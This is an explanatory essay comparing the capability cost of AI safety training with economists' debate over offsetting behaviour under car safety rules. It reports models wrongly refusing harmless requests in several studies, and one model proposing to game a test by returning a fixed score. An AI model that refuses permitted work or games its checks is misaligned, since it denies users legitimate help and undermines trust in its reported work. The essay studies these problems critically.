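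| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 5.7 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 37.8 | 39.0 | 15.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.4 | 13.4 | 10.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 22.2 |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 7.5 | 0.2 | 5.7 | 13.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | 34.2 | 16.8 | 14.8 | 41.9 | 19.5 | 15.0 |

Only the rival methods caused large losses in mathematics and code. W-DOOR made Qwen about as safe as the null-space method did, but it halved Qwen's MATH score, while the null-space method caused no measurable loss. SafeRLHF cut Llama's programming score by a third and made both models much more likely to answer HarmBench's harmful requests, so it may have been a poor fit for these models.

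The null-space method's worst result is on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares the model's answers with those of a much weaker model. Llama's win rate fell by 2.9 points, which is more than twice the combined margin of error and slightly more than the maximum of 2.67% that Niu and colleagues give in their text. Since the win rate started near 100%, the share of comparisons Llama did not win rose by about three quarters.

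### Changing the model in fewer directions

A simpler approach limits how many directions the training can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and adds a correction made by multiplying two thin tables of numbers. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights. The smallest correction, of rank 1, has only 8,000 adjustable numbers and depends on one direction in the input.

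Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses, once by adjusting all the weights and once with LoRA. MT-Bench scores open-ended answers out of 10, and the other figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
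| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 7.65 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 80.9 | 40.1 |
| | All weights | 6.64 | 67.2 | 60.4 | 79.7 | 0.05 |
| | LoRA | 7.64 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 81.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | None | 7.43 | 54.5 | 45.8 | 68.6 | 18.3 |
| | All weights | 6.06 | 9.3 | 32.6 | 66.3 | 0.05 |
| | LoRA | 7.31 | 53.5 | 45.6 | 68.4 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 6.55 | 56.8 | 10.0 | 40.2 | 56.7 |
| | All weights | 3.08 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 39.0 | 0.0 |
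| | LoRA | 6.20 | 53.4 | 12.6 | 40.2 | 7.2 |

MMLU has four choices per question, so guessing scores about 25%. Loss of knowledge alone can't explain why Llama scored 9.3% after all its weights were trained. Mou and colleagues read the answers and found that such models often refused harmless questions. This supports the suspicion that some of the losses in other experiments, including those of Huang and colleagues, are refusals that the benchmark counts as errors.

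LoRA avoided nearly all of this loss on Qwen and Llama, but Mistral still lost 3.4 points on MMLU and some quality in open-ended answers. LoRA also made Qwen and Mistral less safe than full fine-tuning did, with between 7% and 8% of jailbreaks still working, so it preserved ability partly because the safety training had less effect. Llama's original MMLU score of 54.5% is also doubtful. Mixing 12,000 ordinary chat examples into full fine-tuning raised it to 63.4%. So few examples could not teach a model that much general knowledge, so the original score probably reflects trouble with the answer format.

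Developers keep finding new jailbreaks after a model is finished, and each fix could make the model slightly less capable. Mou and colleagues split 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and added them to the training one group at a time. After three rounds of LoRA fine-tuning, the jailbreak success rate on Llama fell from 18.3% to 1.5%. The MATH-500 score was unchanged, and the MT-Bench score fell from 7.43 to 7.16.

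In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tested LoRA on the problem that had produced the largest losses. They trained three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on DirectRefusal, the set of short fixed refusals used by Huang and colleagues. Training all the weights made the models safer but worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level, with slight drops for the 14-billion model on code and the 8-billion model on competition mathematics. A rank-1 correction was enough to achieve this. The same data can therefore cause a large or small loss in reasoning, depending on how much of the model the training can change.

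The two studies disagree about ordinary chat models, and neither establishes why. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA no longer protected ability when the skill to preserve was following instructions. They explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which damage grows with the number of directions the correction has beyond what the safety lesson needs, and shrinks with the number of directions the old skill uses. Reasoning would use many directions and instruction-following few. Mou and colleagues worked only with chat models, and open-ended answers held up well in two of the three.

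### Teaching a model to reason about safety

Reasoning models can also learn to think about why a request might be harmful. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues reported that training two DeepSeek reasoning models on SafeChain, their dataset of reasoned refusals, made the models safer while preserving their performance across six mathematics and coding benchmarks, with some scores rising. Huang and colleagues then found a loss of about 5 points when they trained s1.1-32B on SafeChain. Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite this loss as evidence that reasoned refusals can't fully protect reasoning.

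Huang and colleagues' test was not an exact repeat, since they used different models and only 1,000 examples. The one DeepSeek model in their study lost only one point on GPQA. A DeepSeek model also wrote SafeChain's responses, so the text would have resembled the output of the models Jiang and colleagues trained. This fits Xie and colleagues' argument that training on text unlike the model's own causes the damage. Another explanation, less favorable to SafeChain, is that training on it changes models little. Sun and colleagues found that a SafeChain-trained model with 7 billion parameters gave safe responses to 59% of harmful prompts, compared with 52% for the original model.

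SAVeR², the method of Sun and colleagues, has a much larger effect on safety. It first shows the model a small set of reasoned refusals, then uses reinforcement learning with separate rewards for assessing the request in its reasoning, producing nothing harmful, keeping its answer consistent with its reasoning, and offering a useful alternative when it refuses. Sun and colleagues call these rewards verifiable, but another language model, GPT-4o, assigns them using written guidelines for each prompt. The method trains on mathematics and coding at the same time, and only the rewards for those tasks come from checks such as comparing the final answer with the correct one or running the program.

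The method also corrects any safety gradient that conflicts with reasoning. In the two-parameter example from the previous section, safety called for a shift of (1, −2) and reasoning for (1, 1), and their product was −1. Sun and colleagues replace the safety gradient s with

s − [min(0, s · r) / |r|²] r

where |r|² is the reasoning gradient multiplied by itself, here 1 + 1 = 2. The corrected shift is (1, −2) + ½(1, 1) = (1.5, −1.5), whose product with (1, 1) is zero. A very small step in that direction no longer harms reasoning, although larger steps still can.

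To avoid weakening the safety training too much, they calculate r from the reasoning problems that conflict with it least. As a result, the method may give the least protection to the skills that safety training is most likely to damage.

These are the scores before and after training, in percent:

| Model size | AIME24 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval | MMLU | Average | Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
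| 1.5 billion | 30.0 → 33.3 | 79.8 → 77.8 | 13.3 → 13.9 | 65.2 → 72.0 | 41.4 → 40.0 | 45.9 → 47.4 | 31.0 → 82.7 |
| 7 billion | 56.7 → 56.7 | 92.8 → 93.1 | 39.8 → 33.7 | 89.6 → 90.2 | 48.6 → 50.4 | 65.5 → 64.8 | 44.0 → 92.8 |
| 14 billion | 66.7 → 70.0 | 94.0 → 93.2 | 50.0 → 51.2 | 88.4 → 90.2 | 67.7 → 64.6 | 73.4 → 73.8 | 60.8 → 94.3 |

(Sun and colleagues print 65.8 for the 14-billion model's original safety average, but their eight safety scores average 60.8.)

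Overall ability hardly changed, while safety rose greatly. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 6 points on LiveCodeBench, but the scores are consistent with a test of only 166 problems, which would make the drop about one standard error. The comparison favors SAVeR², though, because it includes extra training in mathematics and code that the baseline model didn't get. A model given that training without the safety training might have improved, and its lead over SAVeR² would be a safety tax that this table can't show. It is also unclear how much the gradient correction contributes, because without it the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on MATH-500, only 1.4 standard errors lower.

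The largest problem is refusal. The 7-billion-parameter model's headline safety scores match those of a version that wrongly refused 48% of harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious, up from 5% before training. A version also trained on harmless requests wrongly refused 22%, but its safety scores were about 3 points lower. None of the five capability benchmarks in the table would show this increase in wrongful refusals.

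### Public prompts, small models and chosen tests

In most of these experiments, "safety" means refusing prompts from public collections, as judged by another model. Mou and colleagues trained on one collection of jailbreaks and tested on others, so their models had to generalize, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman left jailbreaks out. A model that refuses every prompt in HarmBench may still deceive its user or cheat on a task, and a method that teaches refusal with little loss of capability may do nothing to prevent either.

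Many of the models had also already lost some capability to earlier safety training. Llama3-8B gave harmful answers to only 1.4% of the prompts in AdvBench, a standard collection, before Niu and colleagues' experiment, because its maker, Meta, had already trained it to be safe. The experiment therefore measures the capability lost in making the model safer still, and excludes whatever was lost in Meta's training.

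Most of the models have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. The exception is DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion. After Sun and colleagues trained it, the share of its responses with safe reasoning rose from 38% to 73%. Their main comparison gives only one capability score for R1, MMLU, which fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The loss is small, but this score leaves open how the training affected mathematics and programming.

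Results on one model may not predict results on another. In tests by Niu and colleagues, W-DOOR lowered Qwen's GSM8K score by 24 points but Llama's by only 4. When Sun and colleagues tried STAR-1 on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, its average score fell by 4 points, far less than the 17 that s1.1-7B had lost. A loss near zero on two models is encouraging, but a developer with a third model would have to measure again. Researchers who propose a method also choose the benchmarks and settings for testing it, and none of the fourteen benchmarks that Niu and colleagues chose tests for wrongful refusal.

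### Rewarding honesty and care

A 2026 OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, avoids several of these weaknesses. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. One received only standard reinforcement learning data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with invented conversations about health, law, engineering and other subjects, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about irreversible harm.

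The second model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety and benefit, by an average of 9.1 percentage points over the whole set. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and there was a significant decline on 3. It also did better on capability:

| Test | Standard training | With 5% beneficial traits | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
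| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

The gains in science and software engineering are too large to attribute to chance variation in the test questions. They are the best evidence for a negative tax, and one of the study's examples suggests how it could arise. A user asked for help improving a program that detects abusive comments, where the only test was a high score. The standard model proposed returning a fixed high number to pass the test, while the other model proposed training a real classifier. A model that has learned not to cheat has to solve the problem, which is what the user wanted.

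The study has some of the usual limitations. OpenAI tested its own models, many of the tests are internal, and the intervals don't account for variation between training runs. On 16 tests built from real customer traffic, the average gain in safety and benefit was 3.6 points, well below the overall figure. Refusals in everyday conversation also rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

### Whether safety deserves the credit

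A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* raised the main objection to its argument. The commenter doubted that capability would suffer if a developer using RLHF told its raters to reward only helpfulness, and thought it might improve. In that case, the capability gain from RLHF would come from the helpfulness training, and harmlessness would still reduce capability. The essay's writers replied that the capability gain is part of how RLHF works, and that refusals are a minor part of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how much capability the refusals take away.

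The gains in science and programming could have come from the rewards for beneficial traits or from the conversations themselves. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a third model that could help separate these explanations. It used the same 5% of conversations but was rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten tests of alignment and health, so the trait rewards had an effect on those tests that ordinary helpfulness training did not. But their capability table leaves out the third model, so it can't show which explanation accounts for the gains in science and programming.

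Another commenter argued that alignment has a cost even when it makes the model better, if the company could have gained more capability by spending the money elsewhere. OpenAI's result partly addresses this objection, because the beneficial-trait data replaced ordinary training data and used no extra computation, though someone still had to design the data and the rewards.

A third objection concerns systems more powerful than today's. Even if alignment research improves the average AI product, the easiest safe system capable of transforming the world could still be harder to build than the easiest dangerous one. Experiments on chat assistants can't rule that out, and the essay's writers accepted the distinction between the two cases.

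## The view that people's responses cancel the gain from safety rules

The research on AI models described so far measures how a safety requirement affects the product. In the 1970s, economists who studied cars asked how it affects the user's behavior. If owners of safer cars drive faster, an engineer who tests only the car can measure the cost of the safety equipment correctly but greatly overestimate its benefit.

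Lester Lave and W. E. Weber raised the possibility that people's responses cancel the gain from safety rules in a 1970 study of the costs and benefits of car safety equipment. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, credits them as the first economists to challenge the expectation that required safety devices would reduce deaths. Motorists care about travel time as well as safety, so they may give up some of a car's extra safety to arrive sooner.

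People do seem to make such trades. Lave and Weber calculated that seat belts were worth their cost to anyone who valued their own life at $10,000 or more, less than a tenth of the lowest estimates economists used. Most people still didn't wear them. Thaler and Rosen later tried to explain this by comparing the benefit of a belt with the time it takes to buckle it.

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, developed the full argument and tested it in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). According to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), the first federal rules required carmakers to fit a belt for everyone in the car, a padded dashboard, dual brakes, a windshield that resists being pierced and a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash. Peltzman asked how many lives these devices saved after drivers adjusted to them.

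### A cheaper risk

Peltzman thought of drivers as accepting a higher risk of dying in an accident in exchange for more "driving intensity", his name for speed, thrills and whatever else a driver gains by being less careful. When a device makes crashes less deadly, the same increase in speed adds less to the driver's risk of death. That gives drivers a reason to go faster, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls.

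The economist David Henderson recounts on Econlib that he was driving at 65 to 70 mph when his daughter, who was about seven, asked to unbuckle her belt and fetch a book from the back. He agreed, slowed to 55 and watched the road more closely until she was done. Another economist, Armen Alchian, suggested reducing accidents by mounting a spear on every steering wheel, pointed at the driver's heart. In both examples, drivers take more care when a crash would do more harm, and Peltzman argues that they likewise take less care when they are better protected.

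The arithmetic starts from a simple product:

chance of being killed = chance of a crash × chance of death in a crash

Suppose a driver has a 1% chance of crashing in a year and a 1% chance of dying in any crash, so the yearly risk of death is 1 in 10,000. A device that cuts deaths per crash by 20% reduces the chance of dying in a crash to 0.8%. If the driver then takes enough extra risks to raise the chance of crashing to 1.25%, the yearly risk of death returns to 1 in 10,000. Crashes have to rise by 25% to offset a 20% cut because the increase applies to the already reduced risk. In general, a device that cuts deaths per crash by a share c leaves occupants' risk of death unchanged if crashes rise by c/(1 − c).

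Pedestrians get no protection from a seat belt or a padded dashboard. If crashes rise by 25%, and collisions with pedestrians rise in step, 25% more pedestrians die. The table works this out for an imaginary country with 1,000 road deaths a year, a fifth of them pedestrians. (In the United States in 2018, about a fifth of the 36,650 people killed on the roads were not motorists.)

| | Occupants killed | Pedestrians killed | Total |
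|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Device, driving unchanged | 640 | 200 | 840 |
| Device, 19% more crashes | 762 | 238 | 1,000 |
| Device, 25% more crashes | 800 | 250 | 1,050 |

If the device leads to 19% more crashes, 38 fewer occupants and 38 more pedestrians die. If it leads to 25% more, occupants are exactly as safe as before and total deaths rise by 50. Keeler notes that under Peltzman's theory, a rule that makes cars safer could increase total deaths.

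The table assumes that crashes become more frequent but no more violent. If drivers respond by going faster, each crash will also be deadlier, so a smaller increase in crashes would cancel the gain. Pedestrians might notice the faster traffic and take more care, which would reduce the harm. The example also doesn't fit dual brakes, which help prevent crashes and so protect pedestrians too, at least until drivers start braking later.

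### How much of the gain would a driver take as speed?

An online economics textbook, LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, turns the driver's choice into a small model. Let x be the risk a driver accepts, y the driving intensity and S the quality of the car's safety features. They are related by

y = S × x

so a safer car allows more intensity for the same risk. The driver chooses x to make this measure of satisfaction as large as possible:

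(1 − x) × y

Substituting the first equation into the second gives S × x(1 − x), which is largest when x is one half, whatever the value of S. The textbook uses unrealistically high risks to keep its graphs readable. If S doubles from 1 to 2, an engineer who expects intensity to stay at 0.5 will predict that risk falls from 50% to 25%. In the model, the driver instead doubles intensity to 1.0, which keeps the risk at 50% and cancels the entire safety gain.

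That result depends on the formula for satisfaction, and other reasonable formulas give different results. For example, the formula −1/y − 4x describes a driver who cares a great deal about not crawling along but gains little from going faster still. This driver's best choice of risk is x = 1/(2√S), which is again 50% when S is 1. When S doubles, the driver raises intensity from 0.5 to 0.71, and risk falls to 35%. That is a drop of about 15 points, compared with the 25 the engineer predicted.

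Henderson compares this with ordinary shopping. When the price of something halves, people buy more of it, but their total spending may rise, fall or stay the same. Similarly, the safety device halves the risk that comes with each unit of driving intensity. The textbook's driver doubles their intensity and faces the same total risk as before, while the other driver increases it by 41% and faces less. A driver who more than doubled it would face more. Economic theory permits all three outcomes, which is why Peltzman needed data.

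### Predicting deaths in a world without the rules

Peltzman estimated how many Americans would have died on the roads after 1966 without the new rules. Using data from before 1966, he fitted an equation relating the death rate to things that might affect it, including income, alcohol consumption, driving speed, the number of young drivers and the cost of having an accident. He then put later values into the equation to predict the death rate if nothing else had changed. Any gap between that prediction and the actual death rate would be the effect of regulation.

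Engineering studies implied that annual deaths would have been 20% higher without the required devices, so the actual death rate should have been about 17% below the rate predicted without them (100 deaths instead of 120). Peltzman found no such gap. He wrote that the result he could state most confidently was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

The evidence for his explanation was weaker than the evidence for that total. In national data over time, Peltzman found some occupants' lives saved, more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents, much like the row with 19% more crashes in the table above. His cross-section data, which compare different places at one time, did not show occupants gaining at pedestrians' expense. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a short book published at the end of the same year, Peltzman (1975) described the evidence only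 as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

Peltzman's "virtually complete" offset includes both drivers' responses and the safety that buyers would have demanded without regulation. Cars had been getting safer before 1966 as people became richer, and an equation fitted to those years will project some of that improvement forward. A rule that only required what customers were about to ask for would then appear to have no effect, even if nobody drove differently. Simons faced the same problem when estimating the cost of the standards, and excluded equipment that carmakers had fitted voluntarily. Three decades after Peltzman's original study, his *Regulation and the Wealth of Nations* (2007) still treated these as two separate ways for a regulation to lose its effect. People change their behavior, and unregulated progress often brings the same benefits "more slowly and quietly".

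Including speed as a variable causes a further problem, which biases the results against Peltzman's view. If belts make people drive faster, then speed is part of the response he was looking for. An equation that includes the faster speeds will predict more deaths, which makes the actual number look better and gives regulation credit it doesn't deserve. Keeler criticized most earlier studies for treating observed speed as independent of policy, and used legal speed limits instead.

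### Robertson, Joksch and the trouble with the prediction

Economists who were already skeptical of regulation received the study warmly. The libertarian magazine Reason reported in its *Spotlight* (1976) that forty professors of law and economics had discussed the study at a conference and had raised only the general limitations of such statistical work. They broadly agreed that its findings were "the most reliable data available at present" for making policy.

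Safety researchers criticized Peltzman much more harshly. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had combined death rates for different kinds of vehicle. Peltzman's theory says that safer cars endanger people outside them, and he counted motorcyclists among those people. But motorcyclists can die in crashes that involve no car, and more of them will die if more people take up motorcycling. Suppose the new rules cut deaths in cars from 1,000 to 900 while a craze for motorcycles raises deaths among riders from 50 to 150. Total deaths stay the same, and the figures look like a transfer of risk from people in cars to people outside them, even though no driver has become more reckless.

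Robertson also objected to the proxies Peltzman used for things he could not measure directly. Robertson removed the proxies he thought distorted the results, accounted separately for the involvement of cars and motorcycles, and ran the model again. He found that regulation had substantially reduced occupant deaths, and he found no effect on pedestrian deaths.

Robertson's other evidence did not depend on the equation. For years after 1966, cars with the new safety equipment shared the roads with older cars that lacked it. If protection makes people reckless, drivers of the newer cars should have driven more dangerously than drivers of the older ones. Robertson concluded there was no evidence of this. The comparison has a weakness, since people who buy new cars may differ from people who keep old ones, but it tests driver behavior directly, which is not possible with Peltzman's national totals.

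H. C. Joksch attacked the prediction in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), which also contains Peltzman's reply. Joksch reconstructed the equations and found them too unstable to be useful for prediction. Some variables were correlated with one another, some seemed arbitrary, and important factors were missing. The cross-sectional results disagreed with the results over time, and Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers did not match their accident records. Joksch also built a mock model of pedestrian deaths to show how easily such models mislead.

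Correlated variables cause the most trouble when an equation is used to predict the future. If income and the share of young drivers had both risen by 1% a year before 1966, while deaths per mile fell by 1% a year, more than one equation would fit the figures. In one, each 1% rise in income lowers deaths per mile by 1% and the share of young drivers has no effect. In another, each 1% rise in income lowers deaths per mile by 3% and each 1% rise in the share of young drivers raises them by 2%. The pre-1966 figures can't show which is right, because both equations give a 1% annual fall (−3 + 2 = −1).

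If income keeps growing at 1% a year after 1966 but the share of young drivers grows by 3% a year, the first equation predicts that deaths per mile will fall by 1% a year, and the second that they will rise by 3% a year. After six years, the predictions are 6% below and 19% above the starting point. If the actual rate hasn't changed, the first equation implies that regulation increased deaths by 6%, and the second that it reduced them by 16%. Twenty annual observations are too few to separate the effects of several variables that rise together.

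The relationships between variables can also change over time. Keeler found that higher income was associated with fewer deaths in 1970 but more in 1980, so an equation that assumes income has a constant effect could give inaccurate predictions within a decade.

These criticisms cast serious doubt on Peltzman's central number. Drivers may still have responded to the new equipment by taking more risks, because an equation too unstable to prove a complete offset can't rule out a partial one. Robertson's revised model used the same kind of national data, so its favorable result also warrants some suspicion.

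In a 2016 interview with Chicago Booth Review, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said that if an undergraduate handed it in as a term paper today, he would ask her to redo it. But he defended the question it asked, and said his critics accept the basic theory and argue about the size of the response in particular cases. That wasn't true of Robertson, who in 1977 rejected the theory of driver behavior as well as the estimate. It describes the later debate better. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset, but the devices' direct benefits far outweighed it, while *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) found little or none.

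### Some offset, complete offset and a worthless rule

Peltzman also said in the interview that he had never told anyone not to wear a seat belt, and that people who thought so had completely misunderstood him. The misunderstanding comes from confusing three claims: that drivers' responses cancel some of a safety gain, that they cancel all of it, and that the rule is therefore not worth having.

Theory gives good reason to expect some offset. In the driver's model, making intense driving less dangerous leads people to drive more intensely under almost any ordinary preferences. But drivers can respond only to protection they know about. They feel a belt across the chest and notice better brakes, but few of them think about whether the steering column will collapse in a crash. A device can also fail to save lives because people don't use it, which has nothing to do with reckless driving. The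 original federal rule, for example, made carmakers install belts but didn't make anyone wear them. Whether any offset occurs therefore needs to be checked for each device.

Whether the offset is complete is entirely a matter for data. Leonard Evans, a traffic safety researcher, starts on his website, Science Serving Society, from the change engineers would expect if everyone behaved exactly as before, which can then be compared with the change that happens. If E is the expected reduction in deaths and A the actual one, the share offset is

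1 − A/E

If engineers expect a guardrail to cut driver deaths on impact by 10% and it cuts them by only 6%, the offset is 1 − 6/10, or 40%. The offset is zero if drivers don't respond to the guardrail and 100% if their response cancels the whole gain. It is more than 100% if deaths rise, and negative if the guardrail makes drivers more careful.

Even if people's responses completely offset a rule's safety gain, that would not settle whether the rule is worth having. Russ Roberts argued on the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2006) that policy should not aim for the fewest possible deaths, because people also want to get to their friends and families quickly. When Peltzman first presented his work at a workshop, Henderson made the similar point that driving more intensely saves time, which is a benefit. Henderson recalls that Peltzman was asking only whether the law had achieved its goal, not comparing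 costs with benefits.

This argument works quite well for the driver but badly for the pedestrian. Someone who gets a safer car could drive exactly as before and be safer. If they drive faster instead, they presumably prefer it, so the device has made them better off, apart from what it cost. But in the imaginary country with 25% more crashes, drivers get faster trips at no extra risk to themselves, and 50 more pedestrians die. A rule can therefore save no occupants' lives and still be worth something to them, while seriously harming others. Deciding whether to keep it requires putting values on time and on lives, and those values can't be derived from the model or the death statistics.

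### What a cheap rule buys

Offsetting matters to the question of cost because a safety rule's cost has to be judged against its benefit, which offsetting reduces. Suppose a device costs $60 and carmakers fit it to 10 million cars, at a total cost of $600 million. Engineers expect it to save 1,000 lives while those cars are in use, or one life for every $600,000. If drivers' responses cancel half of that gain, the device saves 500 lives at $1.2 million each. The cost per life rises to $6 million at an offset of 90% and $12 million at 95%. At 100%, the device saves no lives, however much is spent on it.

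NHTSA can estimate the cost of a safety device fairly closely. But if we know only that drivers offset between 50% and 95% of the safety gain, the cost of saving a life could vary tenfold, and a more precise estimate of the device's cost would hardly narrow that range. Measurements of how much safety methods reduce language models' performance have the same limitation. A method that doesn't lower benchmark scores may still prevent little harm if people respond by trusting the model with riskier work, though evidence about drivers can't show whether they do.

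Expensive safety rules can also achieve little even when people's responses don't offset their benefits. In the 1970s, the US government's audit office, the GAO, concluded that the lives saved and injuries avoided under the earlier car safety standards were probably worth more than those standards cost. It estimated that the standards introduced for 1971 to 1973 models cost about $850 million, but found no important improvement in the safety of those cars over the best earlier models. The national death rate can be the same whether safety equipment is ineffective or drivers' responses cancel its benefit. Redesigning the equipment might help in the first case but would do little in the second.

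## What users of deployed AI systems lose to safety measures

People who disagree about how much is lost to AI safety measures are often measuring different things. The experiments on open models compared benchmark scores before and after safety training, but customers of a commercial AI service never try the model as it was before that training. They notice when the service refuses a reasonable request or passes it to a weaker model, or when it is slow, expensive or missing a feature. A safety measure can cause any of these losses without changing the model's benchmark scores.

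Testers measure wrongful refusals by sending a model harmless requests and counting how many it refuses. Developers can measure slowness and expense by the inference compute that a safety measure adds to each answer. Finding out what a service withholds requires running the same model with and without its restrictions, which usually only the developer can do. Outsiders depend on the developer's account of when a delayed model could otherwise have been released.

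### Harmless requests that look harmful

Tests of wrongful refusal use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because most models answer nearly all everyday requests. XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) has 250 of these, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). It also has 200 unsafe requests, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. OR-Bench (Cui and colleagues, 2024) has about 80,000 harmless requests that sound suspicious, which language models produced by rewriting harmful ones.

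*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares 21 models on OR-Bench. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests. Many refusals concerned persuasion, politics or other sensitive subjects. Llama-3-8B, for example, declined to create a website because it would feature "debatable content".

Across 21 models, the correlation between wrongful refusals and compliance with harmful requests was only −0.03, so the models that refused most were not generally the hardest to misuse. The 95% range for the true correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.40, so there could still be a moderate relationship in either direction. The result suggests that some developers achieve safety with far fewer wrongful refusals than others. Because the models come from developers with different methods, it doesn't suggest that any one developer can tighten its rules without wrongly refusing more requests.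 Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

Models from the same company can differ a great deal too. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on screening biological sequences for hazards. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins, a difference within the margin of error, but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused almost none of either. The task was to identify the toxins, so refusing to screen them also left the work undone.

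A test also needs a rule for what counts as a refusal, and researchers usually have another model apply it. The judge model in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) checks for denials of requests that sound harmful but are benign. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-step severity scale. Step 1 is a direct answer, step 2 is a hedged or partial answer, step 3 is a clear refusal, and step 5 includes scolding the user or ending the conversation. Suppose a model gives direct answers to 90% of harmless requests, partial answers to 8% and clear refusals to 2%. Its wrongful refusal rate is 2% or 10%, depending on whether partial answers count as refusals.

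### Rates for leading models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives refusal rates on harmless requests in 16 sensitive subject areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested the models through its API with no added instructions, and on its consumer site, claude.ai, where each conversation starts with Anthropic's instructions. The card also gives the rate at which each model responded safely to harmful requests in the same areas.

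| Model | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Safe responses to harmful requests, API | Safe responses to harmful requests, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

These rates are very low. The 2025 models also had low rates. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* reports 0.23% for Opus 4.5, 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic changes its test prompts from time to time, so small differences between the two years mean little.

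The claude.ai instructions made Fable 5.1 safer, but also made it refuse slightly more harmless requests. In the test, it safely handled 486 more of every 10,000 harmful requests and refused 34 more of every 10,000 harmless ones.

Most users will meet fewer refusals than this from the model itself, because every prompt in the test is about a sensitive subject and most real requests aren't. The rate over all traffic is

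s × r + (1 − s) × q

where s is the share of requests on sensitive subjects, r is the refusal rate on those and q is the refusal rate on everything else. If 2% of requests are sensitive, the model refuses 0.34% of those and it refuses nothing else, the overall rate is 0.0068%, or about one request in 15,000.

However, Anthropic ran these tests without the safety classifiers that screen Fable's traffic, so the 0% for Fable 5.1 covers only the model's own refusals. If a classifier blocks a nurse's question about a virus, the table does not count it.

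Other developers' figures can be harder to use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* has a table of safety scores on "challenging prompts" in categories such as hate and gore, but the table has no column for legitimate requests refused. Although the model scored 0.703 on gore and its predecessor scored 0.867, these scores can't show whether the older model did better partly by refusing too much.

### What safety classifiers cost

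Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, published in 2025, screen requests and answers using a written list of what is and isn't allowed, which the company calls a constitution. The research paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded in automated tests fell from 86% to 4.4%, while inference compute rose by 23.7%. Refusals in production traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to be statistically significant in the sample Anthropic used.

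*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version that needs far less added compute, about 1% according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic ran the new system on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found no single method that made the protected model answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

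Most of the reduction in computation comes from checking in two stages. A detector that needs very little computation reads the main model's internal activity during every exchange, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a classifier that needs more. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* puts that share at about 5.5%. If the second check takes 18% as much computation as the answer, running it on 5.5% of exchanges adds an average of about 1% (0.055 × 18%).

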